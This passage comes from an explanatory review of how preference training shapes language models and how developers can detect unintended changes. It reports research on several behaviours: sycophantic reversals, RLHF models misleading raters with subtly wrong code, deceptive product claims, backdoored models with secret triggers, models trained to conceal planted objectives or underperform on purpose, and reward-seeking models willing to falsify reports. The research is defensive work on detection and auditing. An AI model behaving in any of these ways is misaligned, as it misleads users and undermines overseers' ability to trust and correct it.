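| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM 3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
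| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The biggest jump after SFT, in Olmo 3's opinion score, came from RLVR, which uses no preferences. Yang and colleagues conclude that most sycophancy is in place by the end of SFT. However, stronger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data. Some of the effect listed under SFT in the table may therefore come from those models' preference training, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot measure this.

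Counts of changed answers also combine two effects, how far the user's claim moves the model and how strongly the model preferred its original answer. Suppose a claim shifts the log-odds towards a wrong option by 2 nats. A model that favoured the correct answer by 1.5 nats switches, and one that favoured it by 5 nats does not, though the claim moved both equally. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Post-training multiplied the preferred answer's lead by about 2 to 20, so a model could look more independent even if the user's claim moved it no less than before.

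Their results suggest that deferring to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving up a stated answer comes mainly from post-training. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong, and post-training mostly kept the ranking of such sources. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept correct answers, while every post-trained model dropped them more often than its base model did, even at the same level of certainty. The rate was already higher after SFT, and DPO then lowered it in Tülu 3 and raised it in OLMo 2.

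Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that many models also give in to users' disagreement in conversation before post-training. They tested 741 saved versions of 30 models. In each test, they wrote a moral verdict as if the model had given it, then had the user disagree. For Olmo 3 7B, disagreement raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points soon after instruction-like text entered the pretraining data. The test may partly explain the conflict with Yao and colleagues, since a model may more easily give up a verdict that someone else wrote than one it wrote itself.

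In Huang and Cai's data, models' average scores changed modestly from base model to release, by a median of 11 points in either direction. The set of questions a model yielded on changed much more, and it took shape largely during post-training. For Tülu 3 8B, using the version saved after DPO to predict where the final model would yield removed 85% of the remaining error. Using a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%. Two models with similar average scores can therefore fail on different questions.

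### Sycophancy from harmless-looking pairs

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a much larger effect of preference training on Olmo 3 7B than the table above shows. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned when challenged rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. The paper's test averaged results over 11 short challenges to multiple-choice answers, whereas Yang and colleagues used up to four escalating rebuttals, some with invented justifications and citations. The SFT model already scored 60.5% on their test, which left less room for an increase.

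The preference pairs contain almost nothing that looks like sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 include a user correcting a fact, and by a judge model's labels, agreement with the user is slightly less common in preferred responses (5.9%) than in rejected ones (6.4%). But in nearly half of the pairs, the preferred response is simply the one from the larger of two Qwen3 models, which is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one on this test. DPO trains the model towards whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, including, in this case, traces of the model that wrote them.

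Swapping the labels supports this explanation. The model was sycophantic 35% of the time after training on these pairs as labelled, but only 0.6% of the time after training on them with the labels reversed. Across 15 pairs of source models, the log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. SFT on the preferred responses alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, but six other preference losses, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, raised it at least as much as DPO.

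By contrast, the preferred responses in Tülu 3's preference data were picked by a GPT model from the outputs of many models, and Tülu 3's sycophancy rate fell slightly during DPO. When the researchers replaced these pairs with ones from the two Qwen3 models, the rate rose to more than double its SFT level. Preference training can therefore raise or slightly lower sycophancy, depending heavily on which models wrote the responses.

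The model in training often generates some of its own preference data. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show that the model's existing biases can enter this data, and that training can then amplify them.

### Longer and more convincing answers

A model can learn to write longer answers that are no better, and length accounted for part of the apparent gain in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) was an early study of the role of length in RLHF. Correcting for length can lead training to favour confident wording instead, which is harder to measure.

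Confidence matters because raters reward what looks correct to them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's judgements with known right answers, before and after RLHF. It followed standard training practice, whereas earlier experiments had used rewards designed to be easy to exploit. On programming tasks, the trained models wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed all the tests the human evaluators had designed. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for, so the remaining mistakes were harder to find.

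Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in a simulated shop in *Machine Bullshit*. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for whether they are true. A shopper wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices, and asks an AI assistant for help. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and used a judge model to record what the assistant claimed. The table gives results for a version of Llama 3 8B trained with RLHF to maximise the shopper's immediate satisfaction.

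| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, 73% of the assistant's positive claims before training were based on what it knew, compared with only 39% after training. A shopper would therefore learn much less from the trained assistant's claim that the product has the feature.

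Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model treated as true from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. The estimates stayed fairly accurate while the model's claims diverged from them. These first-token probabilities are only a rough measure of what a model represents, but the result suggests that RLHF changed the model's claims more than its ability to work out the answer.

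The experiment rewarded the assistant for how satisfied the shopper was before they could discover the truth, so its reward resembles the thumbs-up reward in the GPT-4o update more than one that also covers accuracy. The researchers measured vaguer faults too, such as empty rhetoric and misleading half-truths, but human raters barely agreed on when these occurred. The shop results are more reliable because the researchers knew what the assistant had been told.

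### Effects on trustworthiness

Those studies each looked for one fault. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) tested five qualities at each stage of training, in three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and in Llama 7B. All four models went through SFT on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, then PPO or DPO on the same data. The table gives average changes from before SFT to the end of training.

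| Quality | Test | Change | Stage with most of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | Recognising that an action is wrong | Misses fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity | Continuing text likely to provoke abuse | No clear change | SFT raised it slightly, then PPO and DPO lowered it |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with biased statements | Up 150% | SFT |
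| Truthfulness | Choosing the true answer on TruthfulQA | Accuracy down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Repeating information that the user asked it to protect | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |

The toxicity result follows from the data. Some preferred responses are toxic (5.7% had a high toxicity score), so SFT trains the model to imitate them. Rejected responses are toxic more often (8.6%), so PPO and DPO train the model to be less toxic.

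The results for stereotypes and moral judgement may share a cause. Li and colleagues suggest that the models agreed with more stereotypes because training had made them more sycophantic. In the moral test, the question was whether an action went against human morality, and the right answer was always yes because every action was wrong. A model that had simply become more likely to say yes would therefore seem both more prejudiced and more ethical, and the moral test can't rule out that this happened.

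The researchers also estimated which training examples caused each change. An influence function approximates how the loss on a test example $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ had more weight:

$$I(z, z') = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If we ignore $H$ and the two gradients are (3, −1) and (2, 1), the influence is −5, so giving $z$ more weight would lower the loss on $z'$. $H$ is far too large to compute for models of this size, so the researchers used an approximation. Their test examples paired the model's responses from before and after a training stage, so a high contribution score marks training data whose gradients point in the direction of the observed change. For PPO, they calculated the scores on the reward model because the policy never trains directly on the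 preference pairs.

The scores broadly matched the benchmark changes, and examples that looked harmful to a human reader mostly got the expected scores. But the researchers did not retrain the model without the suspect examples, which would have been a stronger test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports such a test for Olmo 3, using a different attribution method. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 most suspect pairs identified by that method reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%. Removing 60,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy, probably because the cause was spread thinly across the dataset.

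## Why are these changes hard to see, and how can they be found?

Ferrao and colleagues open their paper by claiming that current alignment methods "induce opaque parameter changes". "Opaque" could mean that developers did not specify a change, that they cannot locate it in the weights, or that their usual tests do not reveal it. A change can be opaque in one of these ways and not in the others.

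### Three meanings of "opaque"

Preference training produces changes that nobody specified, such as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. But developers usually have the data and rewards that produced such a habit, and can often find its source once they look.

Comparing a model's weights before and after training shows which ones changed, but it is harder to explain how those changes produce the new behaviour. The toxicity studies did connect weight changes to behaviour, but the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for, and even then they found small shifts spread across much of the network.

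Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out that standard evaluations detect only what their designers set out to measure. For example, OpenAI had no sycophancy test when it released the GPT-4o update, although sycophancy is measurable. A new test can often catch changes that the existing tests miss.

### Two rules with the same score

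A harder problem is that a model can pass a test for more than one reason. Suppose that in every training prompt the user states a fact correctly, and raters prefer responses that confirm it. The model could learn either of two rules:

| Prompt | Rule A: check the claim | Rule B: agree with the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user is right (every training prompt) | Confirms | Confirms |
| The user is wrong (no training prompts) | Corrects | Confirms |

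If each response to a training prompt has the same probability under both rules, the rules have the same average reward, KL penalty and DPO loss, so the training objective doesn't favour either one. Which rule the model learns depends on its starting weights and on how the gradient steps affect its responses to other prompts.

More testing of the same kind doesn't show which rule the model has learned. If the model answers 1,000 new prompts as rule A requires, a developer can be 95% confident that it departs from rule A on fewer than about 0.3% of prompts like those. But if the user is right in all 1,000, a model following rule B would pass too. A single prompt with a false claim would distinguish the rules, provided someone thinks of including one. A real model could have learned any of many rules, and developers can't list them all.

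This has happened in trained systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The paper also cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Neither system was trained on preferences, so the problem is not specific to that kind of training.

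### Are other methods easier to inspect?

The main alternatives differ in what people can read and in how easily they can undo a change.

| Method | What people can read | What remains unclear | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The full text | How the trained weights respond to the text | Delete the text |
| SFT | The target responses | What else the model learns from them | Restore the earlier weights |
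| RLHF | The preference pairs and the reward model's scores | Why responses score well, and which unscored habits spread | Restore the earlier weights |
| DPO | The preference pairs and the implicit rewards | Which differences within the pairs the model learns | Restore the earlier weights |
| Activation steering | The vector and the examples behind it | What else the vector changes | Stop adding the vector |

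An advantage of SFT is that each example shows the behaviour the developer wants. But its weight changes are no easier to read than those of preference training, and a model can learn more from the examples than is apparent from reading them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined a model that had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on sequences of numbers, though a person checking the dataset would have seen only numbers.

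The researchers found these traces easily, by running 10,000 unrelated web texts through models from before and after fine-tuning and averaging the difference in internal state at each of the first five tokens. For the cat model, the difference corresponded to tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across 33 fine-tuned models, compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying details. But mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may not be good substitutes for models with broad chat training.

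Written instructions are the easiest to inspect and remove, but their effects depend on the weights. For example, the published part of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" instructions does not mention goblins.

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal state while the model runs. The vector is easy to remove but hard to interpret unless it is built from labelled features. Ferrao and colleagues rate most steering methods as no more interpretable than small trained adapters, and give a high rating only to methods that adjust sparse features, including their own.

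Their method is transparent, but it can also reduce performance. With their adapter, the larger Gemma model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Because they could see that the adapter relied on style features, they trained another without access to those features. The win rate recovered only to 5.6%, although the TruthfulQA score rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8. The method is more useful for diagnosing what preference data reward than for replacing ordinary training.

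The effects of RLHF and DPO on the weights are therefore about as hard to see as those of SFT. The intended change is harder to identify from the training data, because a preference pair doesn't state why one response was chosen over the other. The effects of both methods are also harder to inspect or reverse than a written instruction.

### Can developers inspect DPO's reward?

RLHF produces a separate reward model, which developers can test before they train the policy. For instance, they can compare its scores for hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer and correct any bias they find. DPO has no such stage, because its implicit reward becomes informative only as the policy changes.

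After training, though, anyone with the policy and the reference model can compute the implicit reward of any response. Suppose the policy gives the letter to the professor a log-probability of −40, the reference model gives it −48, and β is 0.1. The implicit reward is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. If the same letter without its formal greeting has log-probabilities of −37 and −42, its implicit reward is 0.5, so the greeting adds 0.3. Developers can also split the implicit reward by token.

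The implicit reward comes from the policy itself, so it is not an independent check on the policy. It also tends to generalise less well than a separate reward model.

RLHF allows an additional check that DPO doesn't, because it has a separate reward score. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the difference between two responses in β times the log-ratio equals the difference in their reward scores. If the reward model scores both versions of the letter equally but β times the log-ratio differs by 0.3, training has changed something that the reward doesn't account for. A habit may have spread through association with rewarded features, or training may have stopped before the optimum.

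### Describing the preference data

Developers can also look for unintended lessons before training starts. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe preference datasets automatically, without a list of suspected features. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert both responses in each pair to numerical vectors that represent their meaning, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder to express the difference as a few features out of 32.
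2. Have a language model describe each feature from example pairs, then test the description on new pairs.
3. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, with the difference in length held constant.

Across seven datasets, these features predicted choices better than chance, with an average of 67% of the improvement achieved by a trained reward model. In one dataset, where some raters had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

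The descriptions revealed conflicts between datasets. Raters in HH-RLHF preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests. In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset, and many of the winning responses were unsafe. A developer who mixes the two datasets is training on contradictory preferences about refusals.

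The two-rules problem also arises in Community Alignment, a dataset in which mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Most of the raters were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they disliked the mentions because sustainability had little to do with the question. A model trained on these pairs could learn to leave out irrelevant material or to avoid sustainability altogether, and the pairs would do little to favour the first rule over the second.

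Movva and colleagues used the LMArena finding to repair the data. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no clear loss elsewhere.

That test used a 3-billion-parameter reward model and did not go on to train a policy. The features are correlated with people's choices but may not have caused them, and short descriptions leave out part of what activates a feature. The study also excluded questions with objectively correct answers. A description of the pairs can miss influences that don't show in individual responses. For example, the Olmo 3 data made the model more sycophantic, although few pairs contained visible sycophancy.

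### Reading the weight differences

Outsiders often have a model's weights but not its training data. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for new behaviour in the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights. For each weight matrix they study, they split the difference into independent patterns by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

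Each $u_i$ is a direction in which training changed the matrix's output, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that change. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 in a 32-layer model.

The monitor records how closely the internal state aligns with each direction on ordinary prompts, and flags any prompt whose alignment is outside the usual range. The false alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more text. With $t$ directions and $n$ samples, the rate is at most about $2t/n$, or 0.26% for 1,280 directions and a million samples.

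The most relevant test used five models trained by RLHF on poisoned data. The models refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The monitor flagged an average of 99.7% of prompts with the trigger and raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary prompts. A method that used only the models' outputs flagged between 0.3% and 32% of prompts with the trigger, depending on the model, with a false alarm rate of 2%.

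Zhong and Raghunathan also searched for unknown changes in OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected those that aligned most strongly with each direction, and had a language model summarise what those conversations had in common. Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The number of directions correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest emoji user but did not predict the order of the other two.

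All three models also had directions related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data are public, and about 0.1% of both its SFT and its DPO examples concerned Midjourney, so the method can detect a topic that makes up a small part of the data. Political content made up a larger part, about 2% to 4% of OLMo's examples, but appeared in none of the summaries. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some data may leave a model's behaviour unchanged, which is plausible but hard to distinguish from the method failing to detect a change.

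This kind of search finds only behaviour that occurs in the conversations supplied. If none contains a backdoor's trigger, the summaries won't reveal the backdoor. The comparison with the base model covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effects of DPO from those of SFT.

### Crosscoders and the false "new" concepts

A crosscoder compares the internal states of two models. Like a sparse autoencoder, it describes each state as a sum of a few features, but it learns one set of features for both models:

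$$h_{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h_{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Both models share the activation $f_j$, but each has its own vector $d_j$. (The formula leaves out a constant term.) If a feature's base vector shrinks to zero and its chat vector does not, the feature looks like a concept that chat training introduced.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these "new" concepts were products of the crosscoder's training. The original design limits how many features are used by adding a penalty proportional to the lengths of both vectors, which can cause two errors.

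In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak but real base vector. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.3 times the vector's length. Keeping the base vector adds 0.03 to the loss, while dropping it adds a squared error of only 0.01. The crosscoder therefore drops it, and the concept appears to exist only in the chat model.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses different features to represent the same concept in the two models. A shared feature with a vector of length 1 in each model has a total penalty of 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with a vector of length 1, together have the same penalty, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature.

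Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by measuring how well each supposedly new feature could explain the base model's internal state. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 "chat-only" features from the original design failed the test. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, with no penalty on length, largely avoided these errors. Its chat-only features included ones for several kinds of refusal, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of its chat-only features were active mainly on the formatting tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

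To check whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added their chat vectors to the base model's internal state and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Using all the features closed 78% of the gap in KL divergence from the chat model's predictions near the start of a response, and 59% over full responses. But over full responses, the part of the chat model's state that the crosscoder did not describe was at least as informative as the part it did. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different situations. Like the weight comparison, it covers all the changes between the base and chat models, not just those from preference training.

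Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) later extended crosscoders to models with different architectures in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserving some features for each model in advance. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS-20B. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' answers as expected. On artificial data where the real differences were known, reserving features found more of them but also produced more false ones. They suggest that this kind of comparison might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update before release, but they did not test it on that model.

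### Comparing outputs

A simpler approach needs no access to the weights. Kempf and colleagues gave two models the same 1,000 user prompts, had a language model list the differences between each pair of responses, and grouped the differences that recurred. This method worked about as well as passing the responses through a sparse autoencoder.

Both methods found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of responses, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. Both methods failed on a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was female. The model almost never showed this assumption in its answers to those prompts, so comparing the outputs could not reveal it. Better-chosen prompts might have revealed it, but choosing them requires some idea of what to look for.

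### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model trained to exploit its reward and conceal that objective. Three of four teams found the objective. In an exercise by Taylor and colleagues, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

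Such exercises need many auditors, and an auditor can't repeat one after learning the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests and invented citations. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either SFT or KTO to train the models not to reveal it when questioned, producing 56 models in total. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right.

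| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| The same, plus continuations of many raw texts | 58.0% |
| The same, plus many generated user messages | 53.2% |
| The same, plus many answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| The same, plus transcripts from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| The same, plus a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

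The three best tools all used a second language model to write varied prompts, and none needed access to the network's internals. Tools that read or changed internal states helped with some models. In one group, the agent detected opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with each of two tools that used only prompts and outputs. The honesty vector did harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

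A tool can also produce good evidence that the agent fails to use. In two-thirds of the audits where the agent could ask for raw-text continuations itself, it never did. In another case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent missed that the model was writing programs that worked only on the test cases.

Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then with SFT, but only 22.2% for those trained on conversations and then with KTO. SFT trained models to imitate evasive answers, while KTO also lowered the probability of revealing ones. This is direct evidence that a preference loss can hide behaviour better than imitation does, though KTO also used extra negative examples.

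Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that emerge gradually in ordinary training. But their models were also trained to conceal their behaviours, and models with accidental habits normally lack such training. Success rates on the benchmark therefore don't measure the chance of finding an unintended habit in a released model.

### Does the model follow the user or the grader?

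A model that does what its users want and one that does what it thinks its grader rewards can behave identically in training. Højmark and colleagues call the second model's tendency reward-seeking, and they test for it directly in a study that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in July 2026. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training, so the results concern capability training, not RLHF or DPO on people's preferences.

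In one example, a late version of a model had to give a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data from a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Its written reasoning mentioned the grader, but a belief about a grader can affect a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. Models may also discount claims in a prompt.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and papers in which graders reward a feature $f$, such as a particular coding style, while another authority prefers the opposite. A second copy trained on the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

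$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

If the first copy uses the feature 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. Setting the grader against another authority helps rule out the possibility that the documents simply made one style more familiar.

The gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3, even when users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. It stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than graders. If later versions had become better at absorbing the documents in general, those comparisons would probably have been affected too, so the change seems specific to graders.

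The late version's honesty also depended on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise not to use a restricted tool. In another, it faced penalties unless it falsified reports for a regulator. In both tests, behaviour differed much more between the two copies of the late version than between the two copies of the early version. A good score on an honesty test could therefore mean either that the model values honesty or that it expects a reward for it.

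To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards. The average gap for one coding style was 86 points, and 33 for the unmodified model. Since a model without this training can also have a sizeable gap, the measure is more useful for comparing versions of a model than for classifying a single one.

An RLHF reward model is also a grader, so preference training could in principle encourage the same tendency, but the study did not test this. One of the researchers suggested in a forum discussion of the work, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, that the method could also measure sycophancy or secret loyalties, though they had not yet tried this.
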